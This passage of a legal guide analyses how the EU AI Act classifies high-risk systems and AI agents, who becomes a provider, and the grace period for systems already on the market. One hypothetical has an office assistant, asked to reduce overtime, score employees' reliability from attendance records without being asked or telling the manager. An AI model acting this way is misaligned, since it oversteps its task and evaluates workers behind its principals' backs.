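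But the supervisor only has a suspicion and will use the report to decide what to do next. The system also evaluates an individual's behaviour, which looks like profiling. A provider of exam software should not rely on this example unless it remains in the final guidelines.

A component that meets one of the conditions on its own may still be high-risk as part of a larger system. This rule is especially important for agents.

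### The bar on profiling

A system in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act defines profiling as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

AI systems always process data automatically, so in practice the provider has to determine whether the system uses personal data and whether it uses that data to judge or predict something about a person. A system that scores job applicants does both, so its provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the score is only preparatory.

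The bar also protects people other than applicants. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might otherwise meet condition (c), but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. The employer could avoid this by analysing anonymised decisions without assessing individual recruiters.

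The draft is less clear about simple sorting. The Commission accepts that grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. But it regards a system that assigns children to schools as profiling, although the listed data are mostly practical, such as home address, school capacity and whether a sibling attends. The difference may be that the system uses those data to decide where each child will go. A provider that relies on the filter for a similar tool should explain why its system makes no judgement or prediction about anyone.

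### Documenting and registering an exemption

If a system passes the filter, the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to its provider or deployers. The provider decides for itself whether the system passes, but Article 6(4) requires it to document the assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The draft describes the registration duty as it stood before the July amendment, so providers should check the amended Act.

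According to the European Commission, the assessment should cover:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the listed use in Annex III that it serves;
- the condition or conditions of the filter that it meets, and why;
- why it does not profile people.

Market surveillance authorities can ask for this document at any time. If they disagree with the classification, they can require the provider to bring the system into line with the high-risk rules, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

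Self-assessment is weak because the provider saves money by concluding that its system is not high-risk, and the people affected may never know that it made the assessment. Registration reduces this problem by showing authorities and customers which systems to question. It does not help when a provider claims that its system serves no listed use, because that provider does not need the filter and Article 6(4) does not require it to register.

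Deployers should therefore ask the vendor which of the two claims it is making. The Commission encourages them to check the database when a vendor relies on the filter. If the retailer builds a system for its own use, it has to write and register the assessment itself.

### Sorting or ranking applications

The draft's distinction between sorting and ranking will come up often in practice. The European Commission would exempt a system that sorts school applications by the school year each child is applying for, because that information is already in the application and doesn't indicate whether the child should get a place. A system that ranked the same applications by exam results would influence which children the school considered first.

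For the retailer, sorting applications by shop or vacancy would be similar to the school example, but ranking them by suitability would not. Labels such as "useful" and "less useful" also count as judgements, so the retailer cannot avoid the rules by using them instead of a numerical score.

Filters based on facts are harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a system that checks an official register and reports whether an applicant is a member of the bar. It would also exempt one that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. But it treats as high-risk a system that searches for people with a certain number of years' experience and produces a shortlist, even though the recruiter chose the criteria.

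The difference seems to be whether the system or the recruiter narrows the pool of applicants. In the exempt examples, the system supplies or arranges information and a recruiter decides what to do with it, whereas in the high-risk example the system determines which profiles the recruiter sees. On this reading, the retailer could use AI to add a "certificate confirmed" field to every application. Hiding applications without the certificate would be much riskier, because the recruiter would not see applicants whose certificates the system failed to recognise.

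### Supplying legal references or recommending an outcome

The European Commission also distinguishes between giving an official general information and advising on a particular case. It would exempt a system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, because the officer still has to apply them. The Commission considers a chatbot high-risk if it answers legal questions about a particular person's application, even though the officer remains responsible for the decision.

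A chatbot that reports a fact from the file, such as the applicant's age, can still be exempt. A request for general information ("What are the rules on sickness benefit for part-time workers?") may differ by only a few words from a request for a fact ("How many hours does this applicant work?") or for an assessment of eligibility ("Does this applicant work enough hours to qualify?").

An officer could put all three questions to the same chatbot within a minute. A provider that wants to stay within the filter therefore needs more than a warning in the manual. It could give the chatbot access to legislation but not to case files, and make it decline questions about whether someone qualifies. Officers might still paste in details of a case, so the provider should test whether the chatbot also declines such questions when they include those details.

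## How AI agents are classified

The Act has no separate class for AI agents. Like any other AI system, an agent is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product or if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. These conditions are harder to apply to agents because several agents may work on one case, and staff can give a general-purpose agent a new task by typing a request.

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, by Nannini and colleagues, considers the lack of a separate class for agents a deliberate choice. Lawmakers defined AI systems in technology-neutral terms so that they would not have to revise the definition for every new architecture. Most agents are built as a language model that calls tools, so their architecture is a poor guide to their risk. The legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects.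 Reading invoices and triggering payments does not make a finance agent high-risk, but assessing people's creditworthiness does.

The phrase "Agentic AI" in Annex XIV, the list of codes for assessment bodies, does not change this. It belongs to code AIH 0401, which covers emerging technologies that no other code covers. According to recital 43, the technology codes supplement a code for a regulated product or a biometric system, so the vendor of a recruitment agent needs no technology code. A manufacturer that builds an agent into a medical device may have to ask which code applies, because most agents run on general-purpose models, and systems based on those models have a separate code, AIH 0301.

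The model inside an agent is classified separately from the agent itself. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it is designated as a model with systemic risk. That designation gives the model's provider extra duties. An agent that files meeting notes can run on such a model without being high-risk, and a recruitment agent is high-risk even if its model is small.

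### Where one system ends

Companies often link several agents, each doing a small task. If every agent counted as a separate system, a vendor could split a CV-ranking tool into five modules and claim the Article 6(3) filter for four of them.

Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, when several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". The same rule applies to agents that work through linked actions if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 90, a component that by itself meets one of the conditions for exemption from high-risk classification loses that exemption when it is part of such a combination.

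Suppose the retailer links three agents that sort applications, summarise them and recommend whom to interview. A fourth agent books the interviews. The table applies the draft's reasoning to each agent.

| Agent | If it works alone | In the retailer's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts applications by vacancy | Can probably use the filter (narrow procedural task) | Probably part of the high-risk system, because a misfiled application meets the wrong criteria |
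| Summarises each application | Can probably use the filter if it makes no judgement (preparatory task) | Part of the high-risk system, because the recommending agent sees only the summary |
| Recommends whom to interview | High-risk | Part of the high-risk system |
| Books interviews with people the recruiter has chosen | Can probably use the filter (narrow procedural task) | Can stay outside the high-risk system |

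The summariser's task is modest, but its errors can change the recommendation. If it omits an applicant's forklift licence, the third agent will mark that applicant down, and the recommendation will look sound to a recruiter who reads only the summary. The recruiter must therefore be able to trace a recommendation back to the original application, and the stop button must halt all three agents.

The sorter is harder to classify. Its vendor could argue that sorting by vacancy does not affect the substance of a decision when the agent works properly. That argument is fairly good if applicants choose the vacancy on a form and the agent only copies their choice, but weaker if the agent reads the CV and decides which vacancy suits the applicant.

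Placing a recruiter between the second and third agents would not split the system if the recruiter just forwards the summaries, because the Commission does not let human involvement change a system's purpose. If the third agent is removed and recruiters read the applications themselves, using the summaries only as an aid, the two remaining agents may qualify for the filter again.

Paragraph 90 is worded more broadly than paragraph 75. It rules out the filter for a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating paragraph 75's condition that the linked parts must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, it could rule out the filter for almost any agent that works with others. But paragraph 90 refers back to paragraph 72, which covers a different subject, so the Commission presumably meant paragraph 75 and its limits. Vendors should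 check whether the final version corrects the reference.

### Keeping a component separate

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The booking agent can meet this test. It receives the names the recruiter has chosen, offers each person a time and fills in the calendar. Nothing it produces reaches the other three agents.

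The booking agent still assists with recruitment, so if its provider relies on the filter, the provider should document and register the exemption. An agent that orders stationery for the human resources (HR) department plays no part in recruitment decisions, so it is outside Annex III and needs no exemption.

The agents must be separate in practice as well as on the vendor's diagram. Linked agents may share a memory. If the booking agent records there that an applicant took four days to reply, and the recommending agent treats the delay as a lack of interest, the booking agent has started to influence the decision.

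The retailer can prevent this by giving the booking agent its own storage and access rights, and by blocking the other agents from reading its notes. It can then run the same applications with the booking agent switched on and off. If the recommendations differ by more than they normally do between runs, the agents are not separate.

### Responsibility for linked agents

The draft's rule on linked agents determines the class of the combined system but not who its provider is. If one vendor sells the whole chain, that vendor is the provider. If the retailer buys the three agents from different vendors and connects them itself, it has probably developed a new system and put it into service under its own name, which would make it the provider.

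Under Article 25(4), the retailer would then need written agreements with its suppliers covering the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) can lead to the same fines as breaches of Article 26.

Even good agreements may not show who should be held responsible for an error. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that links four systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' surgical risk. Its scores help determine how much anaesthetic a second system suggests and how readily a third raises an alarm on the ward. After an update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients, the alarm system may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because its vendor tested it with the old scores.

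Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital that connected their systems. The retailer would have the same difficulty if a new version of the summariser wrote shorter summaries. The retailer should therefore test the whole chain after an update to any part.

### Putting one's own name on an agent

Under Article 25(1)(a), reprinted on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes a provider when it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service. If the retailer buys a recruitment agent and presents it to applicants under its own brand, it may take on the provider's obligations even if it changes nothing else. The parties can allocate the obligations differently by contract.

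This rule could apply to more companies than it first appears to. In paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission treats a broadly marketed office assistant as high-risk from the start unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. A retailer that puts its own name and logo on an assistant without such exclusions could then become the provider of a high-risk system, even if its staff use the assistant only to draft emails.

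That result seems out of proportion to the risk, and the final guidelines may avoid it. Until then, a company that wants to rebrand an assistant should ask for a clause that leaves the provider's obligations with the vendor.

### Changing the purpose of a general-purpose agent

Article 25(1)(c) applies when a company changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose the vendor of the retailer's office assistant has clearly and consistently excluded the evaluation of staff, but a shop manager asks the assistant to rank 12 employees for promotion. This use falls within the employment area of Annex III, but it is less clear whether it changes the assistant's intended purpose.

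A single prompt probably does not change the assistant's intended purpose. The Act has a separate category for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition use outside the intended purpose. That category would have little meaning if every such use changed the purpose. On this reading, however, the high-risk rules do not protect the 12 employees, because the assistant is still not a high-risk system and the retailer has no duty under Article 26 to appoint an overseer for it.

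A written workflow is different. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even without altering it technically. The retailer's HR department does much the same if it saves a ranking prompt, connects it to personnel files and shares it with every manager.

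AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* likewise says that a document summariser has a new use case once someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. It advises teams to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. New access to data or tools does not always mean a new purpose, but organisations can detect it more easily than a new kind of prompt.

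A company policy can probably change the system's purpose even without a workflow. If the retailer instructs managers to rank their staff with the assistant before each annual review, it has chosen that use for the whole company. It would be odd if the retailer could avoid the provider's duties by having each manager type the prompt instead of saving it once. The best counterargument is that Article 25(1)(c) refers to the system's purpose, and a policy changes only what employees do. But the Act defines intended purpose through documents such as instructions for use, and the policy works much like a new set of instructions.

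Classification is hardest when nobody makes a deliberate decision. In one of Schnurr's examples, HR staff still screen applicants themselves but use an assistant to summarise CVs, and some also ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. In another, university teachers use an assistant to write sample solutions, then grade exams by hand against them. Schnurr considers it unclear whether either use is close enough to a listed purpose, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which sell such assistants, gave support or input to the research series in which the paper appeared.

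A high threshold also has a drawback, because it gives employers a reason to leave their practices unwritten. If 200 managers each rank 12 employees using their own prompts, the assistant has evaluated 2,400 people, and nobody has tested whether the rankings are fair. An authority could reasonably treat such a practice as the company's own choice if the company knows about it and uses the rankings. A ban in the staff handbook would help the retailer only if the retailer enforced it, for example by denying the assistant access to personnel files.

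### When the vendor invited the use

If the vendor's website shows a manager using the assistant to rank staff, the vendor remains the provider when the retailer uses it that way. The retailer then has only a deployer's duties under Article 26.

An assistant whose vendor never mentions staff rankings is harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class through its own description of an agent, or whether authorities may also consider how people use it. The paper welcomes paragraph 12 of the draft as a clarification. That paragraph would make the vendor responsible unless it had consistently excluded the use.

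*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, considers an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications and concludes that the provider's obligations fall on the agent's vendor. The argument relies on the Commission's statement that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. That statement explains why adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system, but it does not rule out a customer giving a system a new purpose, which is the situation Article 25(1)(c) covers.

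A clear exclusion can keep the vendor's assistant out of the high-risk class, and it removes the vendor's duty under Article 25(2) to help a customer that makes the assistant high-risk anyway. Schnurr points out that the Act does not specify what form the exclusion must take or whether the vendor needs technical safeguards to support it. It is also unclear whether a vendor with a valid exclusion must still cooperate under Article 25(4) when a customer builds the assistant into a high-risk system, because that paragraph has no similar exception.

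Vendors may not know that a customer has changed the purpose. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell them, and a vendor that supplies thousands of customers through an API cannot realistically monitor every use.

### Agents that reach a listed use by themselves

An agent can also start a high-risk activity that nobody requested. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to reduce overtime in three shops. The assistant finds the attendance records, scores employees by reliability and drafts a rota that gives fewer hours to those with low scores. The manager may never learn that the assistant evaluated the employees.

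Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) "not well-suited" to such cases, because the purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour instead of from a decision to deploy it. The vendor could say it never intended the assistant to evaluate workers, and the retailer could say it never asked for this. But both had some control, since the vendor could have made the assistant refuse to score employees and the retailer gave it access to the attendance records.

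The Act does not state that responsibility depends on which of them could have foreseen and prevented the evaluation, though that might be a reasonable test. The retailer cannot list every task the assistant might invent, so its safest option is to limit what the assistant can read and do. If managers need help with rotas, for example, the retailer could give the assistant only employees' availability and qualifications.

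### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly. Its rules assume that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. An agent can use new tools, adapt its plans and work in settings its developer never saw, so its use is hard to determine in advance. An agent with serious effects on people could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

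They illustrate the problem with experiments in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. In the first, in 2025, it found products that employees wanted but sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Newer models may avoid these mistakes, but the legal difficulty remains that a test in one workplace may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in another. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act's accuracy requirement assumes a clear standard for a correct output, which many of an agent's tasks lack.

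Nannini and colleagues disagree and argue that the existing rules already cover agents in principle. They recommend that providers start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than debating what kind of architecture it has. The European Commission also considers agents to be covered by the Act's definitions.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Nannini and colleagues accept that agents put particular pressure on human oversight and cybersecurity, and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They infer that providers may not sell such an agent for high-risk uses, while Gardhouse and colleagues conclude from the mismatch between agents and the Act that policymakers need to change their approach. Both papers rest mainly on legal analysis,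 and no authority has yet enforced the high-risk rules against an agent.

The fit seems to depend mostly on how widely an agent can act. A recruitment agent has a stable purpose that its vendor can test it for, even if it plans its own steps. An office assistant with access to email, personnel files and payroll has no comparable purpose to test. Paragraph 12 partly solves this by making vendors responsible for uses they have not excluded, but it does not help when an agent drifts into a use the vendor has excluded.

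The Commission could address some of these gaps in its separate guidelines on Article 25. The amended Article 96 requires it to issue them but sets no deadline. In its May draft, the Commission said they would explain in more detail when a deployer becomes a provider. As of 6 December 2026, it does not appear to have published them. Schnurr wants them to cover chains of systems, agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and assistants that staff gradually come to use for high-risk tasks.

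## Whether systems already in use fall under the rules

The oversight duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, they apply to a system that was on the EU market or in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For most private organisations, this grace period has no end date. An employer therefore needs to know when each system first reached the EU market, as well as what the system does.

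### The wording of Article 111(2)

Under the amended provision, the Act applies to "operators" of older high-risk systems only if those systems are "subject to significant changes in their designs" on or after the cut-off date.

The word "operators" includes deployers. If the vendor of the retailer's recruitment agent first sold it in the EU in 2025 and does not significantly change its design after the cut-off, the vendor has no duty to build in the controls that Article 14 requires. In that case, the retailer also has no duty under Article 26 to appoint overseers. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's market surveillance authority, also says the grace period covers deployers.

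The system must have been "placed on the market or put into service" before the cut-off, and either event is enough. A retailer that signs a contract in November 2027 and starts using the agent in January 2028 can rely on the vendor's earlier sales to others. Sales outside the EU do not count, because the Act defines both events as taking place in the EU.

Only changes made on or after the cut-off date count. A vendor could completely rebuild its agent in autumn 2027 and still have it treated as an existing system, as long as the new version reaches the EU market before 2 December.

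The provision protects only systems that were already high-risk, which could produce odd results for general office assistants. Suppose a vendor clearly excludes recruitment from its assistant's intended purpose, and in 2028 a retailer turns the assistant into a tool for ranking applicants. The retailer becomes the provider of a new high-risk system, and the assistant's release before the cut-off probably does not exempt it, because the assistant was not high-risk then.

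If the vendor had excluded no uses, the assistant would count as high-risk from the start under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft classification guidelines. The grace period could then cover it, and the retailer might have no oversight duties. This would leave a retailer worse off for choosing a more careful vendor. The lawmakers probably did not intend this, and the final guidelines may prevent it.

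### The cut-off date

The 2024 version of Article 111(2), reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for all these systems. The amended version refers instead to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". This most likely means 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and an annotated version of the provision, also titled *Article 111*, gives the same dates. With these dates, companies have 16 more months than under the 2024 text to launch an Annex III system under the grace period, and 24 more months to launch AI in a regulated product.

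Some official guidance still uses the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines give the new start dates in one paragraph and the old cut-off in the next. The Commission's question page and the Bundesnetzagentur's answers also use the old date.

The final regulation moves the grace period's cut-off as well as the rules' start date, so a recruitment agent launched today can benefit from the grace period. The Commission's original proposal had already moved both dates, as Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed "Digital Omnibus on AI" Regulation* (2026) notes. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published*, a law firm's article on the draft, wrongly concluded that the grace period would not protect systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027.

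The new wording leaves a small doubt, because the sections of Chapter III apply from different dates. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reprints the consolidated text, shows that Section 4, on the bodies that carry out external assessments, has applied since 2 August 2025. Section 5, on standards and conformity assessment, has no special date, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. Only Sections 1 to 3, which contain the classification rules and the main duties, start to apply in 2027 and 2028.

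A rejected applicant could therefore argue that the cut-off has already passed and that an agent launched in 2027 has no grace period. This argument is weak. The European Parliament and Council explained in recital 39 of the amendment that they wanted to give providers enough time and to clarify the rules for systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. A cut-off in August 2025 would have shortened the grace period by a year. Still, the lawmakers could have avoided this doubt by naming Sections 1 to 3.

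### The "type and model" rule

EU product law normally applies to each unit separately. If a new safety rule for toasters takes effect in January, a toaster that the manufacturer first supplies in February must comply, even if the same model was on sale the year before.

Under Recital 39, the grace period for high-risk AI systems also covers later units of the same "type and model" if at least one unit was lawfully on the EU market or in service in the EU before the cut-off. The provider can keep supplying them without additional obligations or certification as long as the design remains unchanged.

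A vendor that sells its first copy in the EU on 1 December 2027 could therefore sell 10,000 identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it makes that first sale on 3 December 2027, every copy has to comply.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Article 111(2) refers only to "systems", which could mean either individual units or a whole product line, so a court would probably follow the recital.

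The Act does not define "type and model", and recital 39 does not explain what makes the first unit lawful. A system that breached an Article 5 ban would clearly not qualify. It is less certain whether a vendor would lose the grace period if its first customer's use of the system broke data protection law.

A launch in name only may also not count as genuine commercial supply. For example, a contract with a sister company that never receives access to the agent would be poor evidence of such supply.

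### Hosted software and in-house agents

The recital refers to "units", a term that fits a medical scanner better than an AI agent. Neither the recital nor Article 111(2) mentions hosted software or systems that companies build for their own use, so readers have to infer how the rule applies to them.

A vendor of hosted software runs the agent on its own servers and gives each customer an account. The Commission treats cloud access as a form of supply, so if the first EU customer got access before the cut-off, that access should count as the first unit. An account that the vendor opens in 2029 would then be either another unit of the same type and model or further use of a system already on the market. The result is the same either way if the design is unchanged.

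It may be hard to prove that the design is unchanged, because a vendor can update hosted software every week without renaming it, and customers usually cannot see what has changed. The retailer should ask for a dated description of the version it uses before 2 December 2027, and for a contract term that requires the vendor to announce design changes.

*Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte written before the amendment, recommends documenting a system's design before the cut-off. Its list includes the categories of data, typical inputs and outputs, decision thresholds, technical set-up and training methods. It also suggests keeping anonymised sample inputs that show how the system behaves. The retailer could run the same invented applications through the agent again in 2028 and compare the results. Different results would not prove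 that the design had changed, since language models can give different answers to the same input, but they would give the retailer a reason to ask whether it had.

An in-house agent enters service when the retailer first uses it for real recruitment. If that happens in March 2027, the grace period should cover it. There is no sales contract to prove the date, so the retailer should keep the release record and the file of the first vacancy the agent handled.

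The retailer should be careful about calling the first months a test. If it tests the agent under Article 60 until January 2028 and only then starts normal use, it misses the cut-off, because this testing does not count as putting the system into service. Informal trials on real applicants might count, but the retailer would then have to argue that its "pilot" was normal use.

Once the in-house agent is in service, using it for more vacancies probably does not bring it under the rules. If the retailer gives an identical copy to its Spanish subsidiary in 2028, that copy seems to be exempt too, because recital 39 covers later units that a company puts into service. But a subsidiary that adapts the agent to its own needs may be changing the design.

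### A deployer that first buys an old product in 2028

Suppose a hotel chain that has never used AI in recruitment buys the retailer's recruitment agent in February 2028. The agent has been on the EU market since 2025 with the same design. Recital 39 lets the vendor sell it. It is less clear whether Article 26 requires the hotel chain to appoint overseers, because the chain was not already using a system when the rules started.

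The text favours the hotel chain. Article 111(2) exempts the operators of an older system and does not require each operator to have started before the cut-off. Its second sentence makes an exception, requiring "providers and deployers" of systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2030. That exception would be odd if the main rule did not exempt deployers. Recital 39 also allows later units to be put into service "without any additional obligations".

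The best argument for applying Article 26 relies on the purpose of the grace period. The European Commission's *Recital 177*, a reprint of a recital to the original Act, lists continuity of use as one aim. The hotel chain has no existing use to continue, and it could have chosen a compliant product. Recital 39 also describes the extra time as being for providers. The chain could appoint an overseer without anyone rebuilding the agent, so a court that interpreted the exemption narrowly could require it to appoint one.

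The first reading is more likely to be right, because the second would require a court to add a condition that Article 111(2) does not contain. Under the first reading, Article 26 does not bind the hotel chain while the system's design stays the same. This is an inference, because no court has ruled on the question and the Commission's draft does not address it.

The hotel chain would still be taking a risk. If the vendor is wrong about the date of its first EU sale, or has significantly changed the agent since the cut-off, Article 26 applies and an authority could fine the chain for not appointing overseers. Before buying, the chain should ask the vendor for evidence of an EU sale before December 2027, details of the version sold then and a list of later changes. It should also test whether recruiters can override and stop the agent, since the vendor may never have had to build in those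 controls.

### Systems the grace period does not fully protect

Article 111(2) does not affect the bans in Article 5. The European Commission confirms on its Q&A page that they apply to all AI systems, regardless of when they were put on the market. An employer that has used software to detect its workers' emotions since 2019 can keep using it only if the use falls within the medical or safety exception.

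Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The amendment did not move this date, so an Annex III system of this kind that enters service just before the new cut-off has 32 months to comply, compared with four years under the original dates. If the design changes significantly, the duties apply sooner.

The wording is hard to apply to a product that both companies and public bodies use. If a vendor markets its recruitment agent to retailers and city councils, the agent is "intended to be used by public authorities", so the vendor must make it compliant by August 2030. Read literally, the deadline also binds retailers that deploy the agent. But the sentence seems aimed at public bodies' use of AI, so a court could decide that, among deployers, the deadline binds only public bodies.

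The retailer may lose the grace period anyway. If the vendor redesigns the agent for its council customers and gives everyone the new version, the redesign could be a significant change. The retailer would then have to appoint overseers. The retailer should ask whether the vendor plans to keep a separate version for private customers.

Article 111(1) covers AI components of the large EU IT systems listed in Annex X, such as the Schengen Information System, which border guards and police use to share alerts. Components on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The periodic evaluations of these IT systems must take the Act's requirements into account before then.

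The August 2027 date used to fall a year after the general cut-off, but it now comes first because the amendment moved only the general cut-off. A component that enters service in October 2027 is too late for Article 111(1) and probably falls under Article 111(2), whose deadline for public authorities is 2 August 2030. If so, it would have to comply about five months before the older components.

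Several sources wrongly apply the 31 December 2030 deadline to public authorities as well, including the Commission's question page and *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). The Commission's draft guidelines give both deadlines correctly. A city council that planned for the December date would be in breach for almost five months.

### Transparency and AI literacy

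Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to older high-risk systems only after a significant change, and Article 5 is the only explicit exception. Taken literally, this would also exempt operators from the AI literacy duty in Article 4 and the transparency duties in Article 50.

That would be strange, because a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours would have to make clear that it is a machine, while an older chatbot that interviews job applicants would not, because it is high-risk. It would also mean that Article 4, in force since February 2025, has never applied to the use of older high-risk systems.

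Other parts of the law support a narrower reading, in which the grace period suspends only the high-risk rules. Under recital 39, a significant change triggers the provisions "applicable to high-risk AI systems", which suggests that these are the provisions the grace period suspended. The new Article 111(4) gave providers of older generative AI systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-made content, and makes no exception for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also describes the transparency duties as generally applying from August 2026, with one limited exception, presumably this extra time for generative AI.

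Article 111(2) covers only high-risk systems. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the delay to the high-risk rules did not release banks from chatbot transparency requirements in August.

Organisations should therefore assume that Articles 4 and 50 apply to their older high-risk systems. Complying costs little compared with the high-risk duties, and most employers have to support AI literacy anyway because their staff use other AI tools. The grace period does suspend the Article 26 duties to tell workers and applicants about a high-risk system, because those duties belong to the high-risk rules. It probably also suspends the right to an explanation in Article 86.

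### The dispute over the loophole

Critics object that some of the most sensitive systems may never have to comply. Soares quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, who called the provision "a loophole" and "a weak spot". Lagodinsky warned that it gives companies an incentive to release systems early, especially riskier ones, because those have the most obligations.

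Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that if a company puts a hiring system, for example, on the market before 2 December 2027, the system may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless the company substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that some companies would rush risky systems to market to avoid compliance costs. These critics spoke before the final text was agreed, but the amendment kept the features they criticised.

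In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), questioned the delay because AI was developing so quickly. According to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*, they pointed out that a later start would leave more high-risk systems outside the requirements under Article 111(2). They asked lawmakers to limit any delay to what was strictly necessary.

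Lawmakers give the main defence of the grace period in Recital 177, which cites the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. Cost is part of this argument. A vendor that trained a scoring model in 2021 may no longer have the records it would need to document the training data. If the Act applied at once, the vendor might have to rebuild or withdraw a product that was lawful when sold, and its customers would lose a tool they rely on.

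Businesses have mostly supported the later start. KIBV (2026), Germany's AI association, called the proposed conditional start one of several "meaningful steps", and Clancy reported that banks welcomed the delay. But a company can want more time to comply without wanting a permanent exemption for older products.

The lawmakers' defence is convincing for a retailer that already depends on an agent, at least for a few years. It is much weaker for the hotel chain that buys the same agent in 2028, because requiring the chain to buy a compliant one would disrupt nothing. The "type and model" rule also gives the older product a cost advantage over a new competitor that has to meet every requirement. A fixed end date, such as the one for public authorities, would provide as much legal certainty as an indefinite exemption.

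Lawmakers could also have kept the exemption for providers but applied Article 26 to all deployers after a transition period. The retailer would then have had to appoint a competent recruiter and monitor the agent, but nobody would have had to redesign it. Recruiters would still have had no stop button if the product didn't include one, but employers would have been responsible for using the controls they had.

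It is too early to know how many companies will use the exemption, and its critics gave predictions without figures. It is probably most valuable for stable products, such as a credit-scoring formula that a lender leaves unchanged for ten years. Agents tend to change more often, because vendors add tools, rewrite instructions and replace the underlying model. Some of those changes may end the exemption, so an agent that an employer bought in 2026 may no longer be exempt in 2030.

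The table applies these rules to the main types of high-risk system. "First use" means the date when the first unit of that type and model went on the EU market or into service, which can be earlier than the organisation's own first use.

| Type of system | First use | Whether the oversight duties apply, and from when |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III system used by a private organisation | Before 2 December 2027 | No, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date |
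| Annex III system | On or after 2 December 2027 | Yes, from first use |
| Old Annex III product that a private deployer first buys in 2028 | Before 2 December 2027 | Probably not while the design is unchanged (inference from Article 111(2) and recital 39) |
| In-house recruitment agent at a private company | Before 2 December 2027, in real recruitment | Probably not while the design is unchanged |
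| In-house recruitment agent that the company only tested under Article 60 before the cut-off | On or after 2 December 2027 | Yes, from first use |
| AI in a regulated product to which Article 14 applies directly, not intended for public authorities | Before 2 August 2028 | No, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date |
| AI in a regulated product to which Article 14 applies directly | On or after 2 August 2028 | Yes, from first use |
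| Annex III system intended for public authorities | Before 2 December 2027 | Yes, by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI component of a large EU IT system listed in Annex X | Before 2 August 2027 | Yes, by 31 December 2030 |

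## Which changes end the grace period

The oversight duties apply to an older high-risk system only once its design changes significantly. The Act does not define "significant change", so companies have to infer its meaning from a related term, several recitals and general product law.

Article 111(2) gives no extra time to comply after a significant change. If the vendor of the retailer's recruitment agent releases a significantly changed version in March 2028, that version must comply on release, and the retailer needs competent overseers from the first day it uses the new version.

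### Significant change and substantial modification

The related term is "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines. In the text reprinted by the European Commission, a change to a system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
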